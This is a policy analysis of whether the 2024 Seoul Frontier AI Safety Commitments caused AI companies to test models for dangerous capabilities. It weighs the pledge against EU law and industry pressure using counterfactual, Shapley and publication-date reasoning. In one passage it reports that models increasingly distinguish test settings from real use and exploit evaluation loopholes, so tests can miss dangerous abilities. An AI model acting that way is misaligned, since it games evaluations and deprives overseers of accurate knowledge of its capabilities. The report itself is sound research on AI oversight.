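# Did the Seoul pledge make AI companies test for dangerous capabilities? Separating its effect from EU law and industry pressure

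## The Seoul pledge, capability tests and the pressures that came with it

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul pledge, are a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promise to assess whether their most advanced models could cause severe harm, and to publish a document explaining how they do it. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the agreement on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in an international series on AI safety, after one at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Sixteen companies signed at the start and four more joined later.

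Since then, testing models for dangerous capabilities has become routine at the leading developers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common practice for developers to publish pre-release test results alongside basic details of a new model. These companies might have run the tests without the pledge, because they were facing much the same demand from the White House, an industry body, government testing institutes and, increasingly, legislators.

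### What a capability test is

A capability test checks whether a model can help with severe harm, such as making biological weapons, attacking computer systems or escaping human control. It is meant to find the most the model could do for someone with bad intentions, or on its own, whereas ordinary quality testing measures how well the model serves a typical customer.

Anthropic's testing of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk is a good example, outlined in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that specialises in such tests. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model than without it. It also measured how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored its accuracy on LAB-Bench, an open-source set of biology questions.

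Those results mean little until someone compares them with a limit. Anthropic sets its limits in a safety framework, a type of company document that sets out which severe risks the company tests for, its limits for them and what it does when a model reaches one. The relevant limit is CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic then has to strengthen its security and its controls on the model's use.

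Other companies arrange this differently. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's plan for "early warning evaluations", which are meant to alert the company before a model reaches the dangerous level. The company intends to run them often enough to get that warning.

Companies can also run capability tests badly. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Even if the pledge led companies to run more tests, those tests may not have been good.

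### Running tests, publishing a framework and reporting results

Running capability tests, publishing a safety framework and reporting test results are separate things, and in practice companies do some without the others. Discussions of the pledge often conflate them, mostly because outsiders can see the documents but not the tests.

Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 was largely a plan. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the company would develop suites of early warning evaluations and aimed to implement the framework fully by early 2025. However, its safety team had already built one set of tests and tried it on the company's models. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published its policy before developing detailed tests, which it committed to do before deploying frontier coding models.

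Some frameworks have little to do with capability tests. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, all but those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and only malware is close to the dangers that most of the other companies test for. The documents can also be thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that a company that adopted every leading practice among the twelve would score 54%, triple the current median of about 18%.

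Companies can also test without telling anyone. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises using only what the companies had made public. They caution that a company with a zero may have done the work without disclosing it, because only one of the promises required publication.

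Companies that report test results usually do so in a "model card" or "system card", a document that accompanies a release. OpenAI, for example, reported that its o1-preview and o1-mini models had reached its "medium" risk threshold because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. A report like that is much better evidence of testing than a framework is, but most tallies have covered frameworks because they are easier to count.

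### What the signatories promised

The full text is short. The copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, runs to a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs. These are the parts that bear most directly on testing:

- **Preamble.** Signatories will publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives the date of that summit, in Paris, as 10–11 February 2025.
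- **Paragraph I.** They will assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- **Paragraph II.** They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately mitigate it, and will check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close.
- **Paragraph IV.** They will set out what they intend to do when a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all if they cannot keep the risk below it.

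Paragraph III concerns safeguards, and paragraphs V and VI concern continued investment and internal accountability. In paragraph VII signatories promise the public some transparency about how they carry out the other commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in the assessments.

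The pledge contains no plain promise to run capability tests. Paragraph I comes closest, saying that risk assessments "should consider model capabilities", the setting in which people use the model and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider results from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". The preamble endorses current best practice in general terms, including red-teaming (having people attack a system to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats. Companies can base their thresholds on safeguards, deployment contexts or estimates of risk instead of capabilities, so a company could probably comply with the wording of the pledge with very little testing of the kind Anthropic did. But a company that chooses capability thresholds under paragraph II can only find out whether a model has crossed one by testing it. The pledge sets a deadline only for the framework.

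The pledge applies only to "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It names no one to decide which models qualify. A company some distance behind the leaders can plausibly claim that none of its models are covered, and a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next.

The White House promises of 2023 had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues note that the first version applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier, and that a second version two months later applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The second wording covers every signing company's next big model. The Seoul text returned to an industry-wide standard, although it also covers models that only equal the best.

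The text also describes the commitments as voluntary, sets no penalty such as a fine or expulsion, and appoints no monitor. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why. On the day of the announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and added that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

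### Who signed, and who published

That press release lists the original sixteen companies, which would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". Three had already published theirs: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind four days before the announcement. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the release that the pledge would promote broader use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year".

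On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the UK government added four companies to the official page for the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They were the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax and the American companies Magic and Nvidia.

METR keeps a running list of who has published, in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025 the twenty stood as follows.

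| Position in December 2025 | Original signatories | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published before the pledge | Anthropic, Google (DeepMind), OpenAI | none |
| Framework published after the pledge | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung Electronics | none |
| No framework published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

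That makes twelve with a framework and six without. METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of the twenty signatories as in breach, including all three Chinese ones. The two counts differ only because the paper gives no credit for IBM's and Samsung's documents.

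METR (2025) already listed the same twelve signatories in March 2025, when xAI's framework was still a draft, so no other signatory published a first framework in the nine months that followed. Seventeen of the twenty signatories were late adopters, meaning they had no published framework on the day of the announcement, and nine of them had published one by the end of 2025. Any effect of the pledge on publication would have to appear mainly among the late adopters. The pledge could also have changed how the other three companies test, but that is harder to observe.

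### What else was pushing

Some AI companies had already promised to test their models before the Seoul pledge of May 2024. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House announcement of July 2023, in which seven companies committed to internal and external security testing before release, covering risks that included biosecurity and cybersecurity. Eight more companies joined that September, according to Wang and colleagues. A comparison of the two lists shows that nine of the original sixteen Seoul signatories had already made the White House promise, as had Nvidia, a later signatory. For those ten, Seoul added thresholds, the promise to hold back a model, and the framework with its deadline. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* recorded that eight of the sixteen had also agreed at Bletchley Park to deepen access to their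 future models before release.

Google DeepMind published its framework on the Friday before the summit. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it in Seoul, so the summit may have influenced the timing even though the framework came first. On the Monday, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers that works on shared safety practices, admitted Amazon and Meta as members. Both had to show a track record of building safety measures into development. On the Tuesday, the day of the pledge, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gave the AI Act its final approval, as Radel-Cormann (2024) reported in *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU*.

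Next, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced agreements that would give government testers at the institute access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. In China, seventeen developers made a parallel set of safety commitments.

European rules were taking shape before the Paris deadline. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, from January 2025, quotes a draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The draft committed signatories to adopt a safety and security framework and make it available to EU officials. A company drafting its Seoul framework that winter could see that it would soon want a similar document for the EU. The European Commission announced the final version of the Code in *General-Purpose AI Code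 of Practice now available* (2025). By December 2025, IBM and Mistral AI had both signed the Code, Bengio and colleagues report, but neither had published the framework it promised in Seoul.

California and New York followed with disclosure laws, which the law firm Cooley covers in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Another firm, Davis Polk, gives the date on which New York's duties begin. The EU's powers to enforce its rules on the most advanced models took effect in August 2026, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes them.

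| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies promise the White House to test before release | AGORA |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join the White House commitments | Wang and colleagues |
| November 2023 | Eight future Seoul signatories agree to deepen pre-release access to models | Infosecurity Magazine |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its safety framework | Dragan and colleagues |
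| 20 May 2024 | Amazon and Meta join the Frontier Model Forum | Frontier Model Forum |
| **21 May 2024** | **Sixteen companies sign the Seoul pledge** | UK government |
| 21 May 2024 | Council of the EU gives the AI Act final approval | Radel-Cormann |
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute signs agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | NIST |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese developers publish their own commitments | Bengio and colleagues |
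| **10–11 February 2025** | **Paris summit, the pledge's deadline for frameworks** | *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* |
| 10 July 2025 | EU Code of Practice appears in final form | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties on general-purpose models begin to apply | European Commission |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Cooley |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the final RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Cooley, Davis Polk |
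| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement powers begin, including fines of up to 3% of global turnover | European Commission |

This table omits customers and investors because their pressure rarely comes with a date. The rows are also not all independent. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes legislation as using the companies' frameworks as a source and point of reference, so some of the later legal pressure may be partly a result of the Seoul pledge. By the summer of 2026 the pressures overlapped. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI were all publishing or updating fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. All five had signed the Seoul pledge.

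Amazon promised the White House in July 2023 that it would test its models, joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024 and signed the Seoul pledge the next day. It later published a framework, and by the end of 2025 it had signed the EU Code. Wang and colleagues argue that companies making public commitments should have to report what they did about each one, so that people can tell whether the commitments changed anything. The Seoul text does not require signatories to say what they would have done anyway. It is therefore hard to tell which tests, if any, Amazon would have skipped had it taken all the other steps but not signed the Seoul pledge.

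## What it means to say that the pledge caused a test

If the Seoul pledge caused Amazon to run a capability test, then Amazon would not have run that test without the pledge. Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence, meaning that one event would not have occurred had the other not occurred (Andreas and Guenther 2022). Such a claim is hard to check because it compares two courses of events, only one of which happened.

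### The effect on one company

Write Y(1) for what a company does with the pledge in place, and Y(0) for what it would have done without the pledge. Each is 1 if the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and 0 if it does not. The pledge's effect on that company is

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

with every other pressure on the company left as it was. An effect of 1 means that the company tests only because of the pledge. An effect of 0 means that it would test either way, or that it tests in neither case. The effect could even be −1, for example if a company published a framework and let the document stand in for tests that it would otherwise have run.

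Here, "without the pledge" means that the pledge never existed, not that one company declined to sign it. If only Amazon had declined, the other fifteen companies would still have signed, and journalists and officials would probably have asked Amazon why it had not. So the pledge may have affected companies that never signed it, and Amazon's signature may have mattered less than the pledge's existence.

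The same notation applies to publishing a safety framework, where the effect is easier to work out for some companies. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks months before Seoul, so their Y(0) is almost certainly 1 and the effect is 0. The eight signatories that *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts as in breach have a Y(1) of 0, so the pledge cannot have had a positive effect on them. For tests, outsiders often know neither Y(0) nor Y(1).

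### Selection, anticipation, overdetermination and indirect effects

One way to estimate Y(0), what signatories would have done without the pledge, is to look at companies that did not sign. This fails if the companies that signed were the ones already inclined to test, a problem called selection. Some companies were clearly inclined to test before Seoul. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, reports that the pledge drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

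Selection can greatly distort estimates of the pledge's effect. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that sixteen companies sign and sixteen similar ones do not. Twelve signatories test, but ten of them would have tested without the pledge. Four non-signatories test, and the pledge has no influence on them. The testing rates are 75% and 25%, so comparing the two groups could suggest that the pledge raised testing by 50 percentage points. In fact, it changed the behaviour of two of the sixteen signatories, an increase of 12.5 points. The other 37.5 points of the gap would have existed without the pledge.

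Another way is to compare a company with its own past. The problem is that companies act on rules they expect as well as rules that already bind them. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and called for a finished Code of Practice by 2 May 2025. A company that hired a testing team in the autumn of 2024 may have done so to meet the pledge's deadline in Paris, or to prepare for European duties that would begin the following August. From January 2025, its staff could also read in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* that lawmakers might make companies' safety frameworks part of regulation.

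Anticipation of the pledge can also hide its effect. If Google DeepMind hurried its framework out to have something to show in Seoul, a before-and-after comparison would put the framework in the "before" period even though the pledge helped to produce it.

Overdetermination is a harder problem because it remains even when someone knows all the facts. It arises when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome, so removing any one of them changes nothing. Amazon, for example, has signed both the pledge and the EU Code. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. If the Code and the pledge would each have been enough to make Amazon test, the effect of each is 0, even though Amazon has reasons to test. This will not apply to every signatory,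 because the European Commission states that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. A smaller signatory may therefore be under no such legal pressure.

Finally, the pledge may have had indirect effects, through other things it influenced. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office wrote that SB 53, his California law on frontier AI, "codifies these voluntary commitments" on safety testing. The office did not name Seoul, and some of the companies it mentions had made similar promises to the White House. But if the pledge did shape the law, a test a company runs to comply with the law is partly a result of the pledge.

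The formula above misses this because it leaves the law as it was, so it measures the direct effect. To get the total effect, Y(0) has to describe a world in which the law is also what it would have been without the pledge. The total effect can therefore be larger than the direct effect, or smaller if legislators held back because companies had already made promises.

### One company under three pressures

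Suppose a company tests its models if the pressures on it add up to at least 3. The pledge counts for 2, the law for 3 and industry pressure for 2. These weights are made up for illustration.

The total is 7 with all three pressures present, 5 without the pledge, 4 without the law and 5 without industry pressure. The company tests in every case, so the effect of removing any one pressure is 0.

Before the law exists, the total is 4. Without the pledge it falls to 2 and the test stops, so the pledge's effect is 1. Industry pressure also has an effect of 1, for the same reason.

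The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives yet another answer. Each pressure's share is the average of what it adds when the pressures are introduced one at a time, in every possible order. In this example, a pressure adds something only if it raises the total from below 3 to 3 or more.

| Order of arrival | Running total | Pressure that starts the test |
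|---|---|---|
| Pledge, law, industry | 2, 5, 7 | Law |
| Pledge, industry, law | 2, 4, 7 | Industry |
| Law, pledge, industry | 3, 5, 7 | Law |
| Law, industry, pledge | 3, 5, 7 | Law |
| Industry, pledge, law | 2, 4, 7 | Pledge |
| Industry, law, pledge | 2, 5, 7 | Law |

Adding the law triggers the test in four of the six orders, and adding the pledge or industry pressure triggers it in one each. Their Shapley values are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

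The pledge's share of the test can correctly be given as 0, 1 or 1/6, depending on the background assumed. The share is 0 if the law and industry pressure are both present, and a government needs this figure if it is deciding in 2026 whether letting the pledge lapse would do any harm. The share is 1 if there is industry pressure but no law, which is the relevant figure for whether the pledge mattered when it was new. The share is 1/6 when averaged over every background, including ones that never occurred, such as a law with no pledge and no industry pressure. This average is useful for dividing credit for one test among the three pressures so that their shares add up to one.

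Indirect effects can change the first of these answers. If the law would not exist without the pledge, removing the pledge removes 5 of the 7, and the test stops because industry pressure is not enough by itself. The pledge's direct effect is still 0, but its total effect is 1. This requires the pledge to have a very strong influence on the law. If legislators would have passed a weaker version without the pledge, with a weight of 1 instead of 3, that and industry pressure would reach 3 and the company would still test. The pledge would then have no total effect on whether this company tests, even though it gave the law two-thirds of its force.

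### Months gained

The pledge can affect when a company starts testing, as well as whether it does. Let T(1) be the date it starts with the pledge in place, and T(0) the date it would have started without the pledge. The gain from the pledge is T(0) − T(1), the time by which it brings testing forward.

Suppose that the invented company starts testing as soon as the pressures on it reach 3. Industry pressure is present throughout, the pledge is made on 21 May 2024, and the law exerts its full pressure from 2 August 2025, when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The company starts testing in May 2024 with the pledge, but would have started in August 2025 without it. The pledge therefore causes a little over fourteen months of extra testing and has no effect after that.

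The gain is shorter if the company anticipated the law. If the expected law already counted for 1 at the start of January 2025, the company would have begun then without any pledge, and the gain is about seven months. Indirect effects can lengthen the gain. If the pledge brought the law forward by half a year, the company would otherwise have waited until February 2026, and the gain is about twenty months. The value of the gain depends on which models the company released in those months, and is very small if it released no frontier models.

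Dates also help with preemption, an old puzzle in the philosophy of causation in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced later. David Lewis's 1973 theory is the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts that he later revised it radically because of doubts about preemption. For the invented company, the law is the backup. Without the pledge, the company would still have tested eventually, but not in 2024.

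### Should an overdetermined cause get credit?

Many people dislike the conclusion that three pressures can together produce a test while each has an effect of 0. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have argued about such cases at length because several donors and charities often contribute to the same outcome.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues for sharing the credit among causes. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus at about the same time. If either had been missing, the other would still have invented it, so on the simple counterfactual measure neither contributed anything. The measure can also give too much credit. If two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000, it credits each with the whole benefit. The invented company shows both faults. The effects of the pressures add up to 0 when all three are present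 and to 2 before the law, although there is only one test. Shapley values always add up to the total, and causes that contribute equally get equal shares.

Sempere also gives an example from AI, in which ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it. Suppose the first release does all the harm, which totals 10 million units. Any nine of them would have caused the same harm without the tenth, so each person's share of the blame is zero by the counterfactual measure but one million units by the Shapley value.

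David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* makes a related argument about incentives. Manheim notes that Western regulators authorised three good COVID-19 vaccines in late 2020, so each looks nearly worthless in hindsight given the other two. He supposes that each of three teams had an independent 50% chance of success. Each team then had a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, but the chance that at least one team would succeed was 87.5%. If every funder counted only its own 12.5%, Manheim argues, they might all refuse a project that was well worth funding.

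The opposing argument goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (Parfit, 1984) rejects the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each participant with a fraction of the joint result, and asks instead what difference an act makes. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* retells his case of a rescue that saves a hundred people if four rescuers join. In Parfit's version all four are necessary, and one of them could instead save fifty people elsewhere alone. A rescuer who counts shares compares those fifty with a quarter of the hundred, which is twenty-five, and leaves to save the fifty, so the hundred die. Each rescuer's Shapley value is also twenty-five. The same post denies that individual effects should add up to the total. If two out of three judges vote for a debater, each of those two votes was necessary for the win,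 and so was the debater's own performance.

Shapley values can also reward redundant work. A commenter under Manheim's post considers three teams that can each spend 2 on a 50% chance of a result worth 8. The expected profit is 2 if one or two teams try, but only 1 if all three do. Each team's Shapley value when all three try is still 1/3, so if teams join whenever their value is positive, all three will join and the group will be worse off than if one or two had tried. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, replied that a positive value only shows that joining is better than doing nothing, and that the teams should compare it with their other options.

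Much of the disagreement depends on whether the other parties have already decided. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested using the Shapley value only when the others' decisions are still "live". Manheim accepted this, but argued that large funders' decisions are nearly always live, because the funders meet again and adjust to one another. When only one party is undecided, the Shapley value and the simple counterfactual are the same.

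Parfit argued in 1984 that an act could be wrong because it belonged to a set of acts that together caused harm, even if the act made no difference by itself. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, notes that this part of his argument rested mainly on intuitions about overdetermined cases. Parfit later gave it up, conceding in a rough draft of *What We Together Do* (1988) that "the mistake was mine". Looking at sets is still useful for the pledge, because removing the pledge and the law together stops the invented company's test, although removing either one alone does not.

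For the Seoul pledge there are three further objections to Shapley credit, and together they are probably decisive.

1. It ignores order. Sempere expects this to be the most controversial of its properties. The law gets 4/6 of the credit for the invented company's test even if the company had been testing for a year before the law existed. That is a strange way to write history.
2. It depends on how someone counts the causes. Sempere shows this with an Indian vaccination programme, where the shares change if one treats the government as ten agencies instead of one. The same happens here. Split the law into a European law and a Californian one, each with a weight of 3, and the pledge's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12. Nothing about the company has changed.
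3. It needs facts that nobody has. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the Shapley value is right in principle for results that appear only past a threshold. But to compute it one must know what every hypothetical combination of contributors would have achieved, and often nobody knows even where the threshold is. Three pressures make eight combinations, counting the one with no pressure at all. The period since 2023 shows only a few of them, and never the law in a world without the pledge.

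Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide praise or funding. The plain difference is a better measure of how much testing the pledge caused, as long as whoever uses it specifies the date and the other pressures they have in mind.

### How evidence separates the explanations

Since nobody can observe Y(0), investigators have to infer it from traces. What counts about a trace is how much likelier it is if the pledge was the cause than if it was not. *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, a paper that applies this method to research on climate politics, gives the rule:

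posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare two explanations before anyone looks at the evidence, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The paper's reanalysis of two published studies in these terms largely supported the argument of one and reached a different conclusion from the other.

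The probabilities below are invented. They concern whether the pledge caused a late adopter to publish its framework. The last column starts from a 50% chance that the pledge was the cause.

| Observation | Probability if the pledge was the cause | Probability if it was not | Likelihood ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework cites Seoul | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Framework does not cite Seoul | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 14% |
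| Company publishes just before the pledge's deadline | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| Company publishes at some other time | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 17% |

A framework that cites the Seoul pledge is almost no evidence that the pledge caused the testing, because a signatory would probably mention it whatever its real reasons were, since doing so is easy. A framework that didn't mention the pledge would be much stronger evidence that the pledge was not the cause. Publication just before the deadline is strong evidence that it was, because without the pledge a company would have had little reason to choose that fortnight. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls roughly this kind of evidence a smoking gun because it strongly supports one explanation without quite ruling out the others. Evidence that both confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest is rare in practice, according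 to the same page.

The 0.05 is the weak point, because it holds only if the rival explanation has no connection to that winter. If the company was instead preparing for the EU Code, whose drafts were appearing in the same months, the probability might be 0.3. The ratio would then drop from 16 to 2.7, and the 94% would become 73%. We also can't simply multiply the ratios for the citation and the date, because a company that hurries to meet the Seoul deadline is also more likely to cite Seoul.

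Searching a single case for such traces is called process tracing. According to IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, the method can explain how and why a cause produced an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. For example, an internal email telling staff to finish the framework before Paris would show that the pledge set the date, but not whether the company would have published the same document six months later for the EU, or whether anyone there ran a test they would otherwise have skipped.

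## Evidence from dates: when companies published their frameworks

The pledge gave signatories until the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, to publish their frameworks. If that deadline influenced them, many should have published shortly before it. Of the nine late adopters that have published a framework, six appear to have done so between 3 and 10 February.

### The nine dates

Some of the dates are easy to establish. Naver (2024) gives 17 June 2024 as its framework's "Initial Publication Date", and the company put out a press release the same day. Meta issued the "first iteration" of its framework on 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025), and G42 announced its own on 6 February (G42, 2025). The change log in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives 8 February for the first version.

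The other frameworks are harder to date. Amazon's has no date on it, but the file name ends in "final-2-9", which probably means 9 February. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* (Wildeford), written at the Paris summit, lists it among the documents already published. The file name of xAI's first draft (2025) includes 10 February, and the company reissued the draft ten days later.

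The web address of Cohere's framework includes "february-2025", which gives the month but not the day. METR appears to list the twelve frameworks in order of publication and puts Cohere between G42 and Microsoft, which would mean 6 to 8 February. Nvidia comes last, after xAI, and METR had Nvidia's framework by March. Magic comes before Naver, which fits this order because METR linked to the English web version that Naver (2024) posted in August 2024.

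Magic published its framework before it signed the Seoul pledge. Clark (2024), in the newsletter *Import AI 378* of 6 July 2024, described the framework as already published. Seven months later, on 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that the UK government had just added Magic to the list of signatories.

| Company | On the public list of signatories from | Framework first published | Days before the summit opened |
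|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 21 May 2024 | 17 June 2024 | 238 |
| Magic | 7 February 2025 | by 6 July 2024 | at least 219 |
| Meta | 21 May 2024 | 3 February 2025 | 7 |
| G42 | 21 May 2024 | 6 February 2025 | 4 |
| Cohere | 21 May 2024 | February 2025, probably 6–8 | probably 2–4 |
| Microsoft | 21 May 2024 | 8 February 2025 | 2 |
| Amazon | 21 May 2024 | about 9 February 2025 | about 1 |
| xAI (draft) | 21 May 2024 | 10 February 2025 | 0 |
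| Nvidia | 7 February 2025 | after xAI's draft, by March 2025 | missed the deadline |

Magic is a clear case of selection, since it had already written a framework when it joined the pledge to write one. The pledge may still have had some influence, because Magic published its framework at most 46 days after the Seoul announcement. But Clark describes the framework as similar in spirit to those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR, which had worked with both companies, advised on it. These are more direct sources of influence than a pledge Magic had not yet publicly joined.

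Naver published its framework 27 days after signing the pledge. That is a short time for a large company to write and approve such a document, so the work had probably started before the summit. Naver's press release presents the framework as the next step after its 2021 ethics principles and a 2022 internal ethics consultation process.

### Could the cluster be chance?

There are 266 days from 21 May 2024 to 10 February 2025, counting both. If a framework was equally likely to appear on any of them, its chance p of appearing in the last eight was 8/266, or about 3%. The expected number out of nine is 9 × 8/266, or about 0.27. The chance of six or more comes from the binomial distribution:

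P(6 or more) = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), for k = 6 to 9

This comes to about 6 in 100 million. The calculation is somewhat rough, because Nvidia published outside the 266 days, Magic was not yet a public signatory, and Cohere's exact date is inferred. The next table shows the result under different assumptions.

| Frameworks counted | Period | Number in the period | Expected number | Chance of at least that many |
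|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | Last 8 days | 6 | 0.27 | 6 in 100 million |
| All nine, assuming Cohere published earlier | Last 8 days | 5 | 0.27 | 3 in a million |
| Eight, leaving out Nvidia | Last 8 days | 6 | 0.24 | 2 in 100 million |
| Seven original signatories | Last 8 days | 6 | 0.21 | 5 in a billion |
| Seven, assuming Cohere published earlier | Last 8 days | 5 | 0.21 | 5 in 10 million |
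| All nine | Last 14 days | 6 | 0.47 | 2 in a million |

The eight-day period starts on the day Meta published, and picking a period after seeing the data can make a cluster look more surprising than it is. The last row therefore widens the period to two weeks, which makes the result about 27 times more likely, though its probability is still tiny.

When Meta's framework came out, one commentator predicted that several more would follow within a week, as companies tried to look as though they were meeting the Seoul commitments before the Paris summit. Five more appeared by 10 February, if the date inferred for Cohere's framework is right.

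The exact probabilities are unreliable because they assume that the companies chose their dates independently, when in fact these companies watch one another and hire from the same pool of advisers. If something affected all of them at once, the six publications are closer to one event than to six independent ones. So the calculation rules out coincidence but does not identify the common cause.

The pace of publication is more informative. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published three frameworks in the eight months or so before the pledge. In the first 258 days after it, only Naver and Magic published one. Six more followed in the last eight days before the deadline, a daily rate almost a hundred times higher. The announcement in Seoul did not visibly speed up publication until the deadline was close.

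### Other reasons to publish that week

European law, the most obvious rival explanation, fits the timing badly. The finished Code of Practice was not due until 2 May 2025, 81 days after the Paris summit opened, so companies could not yet sign or breach it. The Code may well explain why a company was working on a framework at the time, but it does not explain why six companies finished theirs in the same eight days.

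The odds worked out earlier for a late adopter depended on whether, without the pledge, a company would have had a 0.05 or a 0.3 chance of publishing just before the deadline. If it was equally likely to publish on any of the 266 days, its chance of publishing in the last fortnight was 14/266, or 0.053. There was no EU milestone nearby, so 0.3 looks too high for a company that was only preparing for the Code.

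Publicity is harder to dismiss, because two companies that already had frameworks also published something that week. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February, introduced stronger security protocols. On 7 February, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported progress on the company's promises from Bletchley and Seoul, "ahead of the Paris AI Action Summit". Also on 7 February, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a tool for AI companies to report on their safety practices. MLex notes that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and Google all supported it.

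Google DeepMind had also published its first framework four days before the Seoul summit, when there was no deadline. So a summit can be reason enough to publish, and some of the six late adopters might have brought frameworks to the Paris summit even without the pledge.

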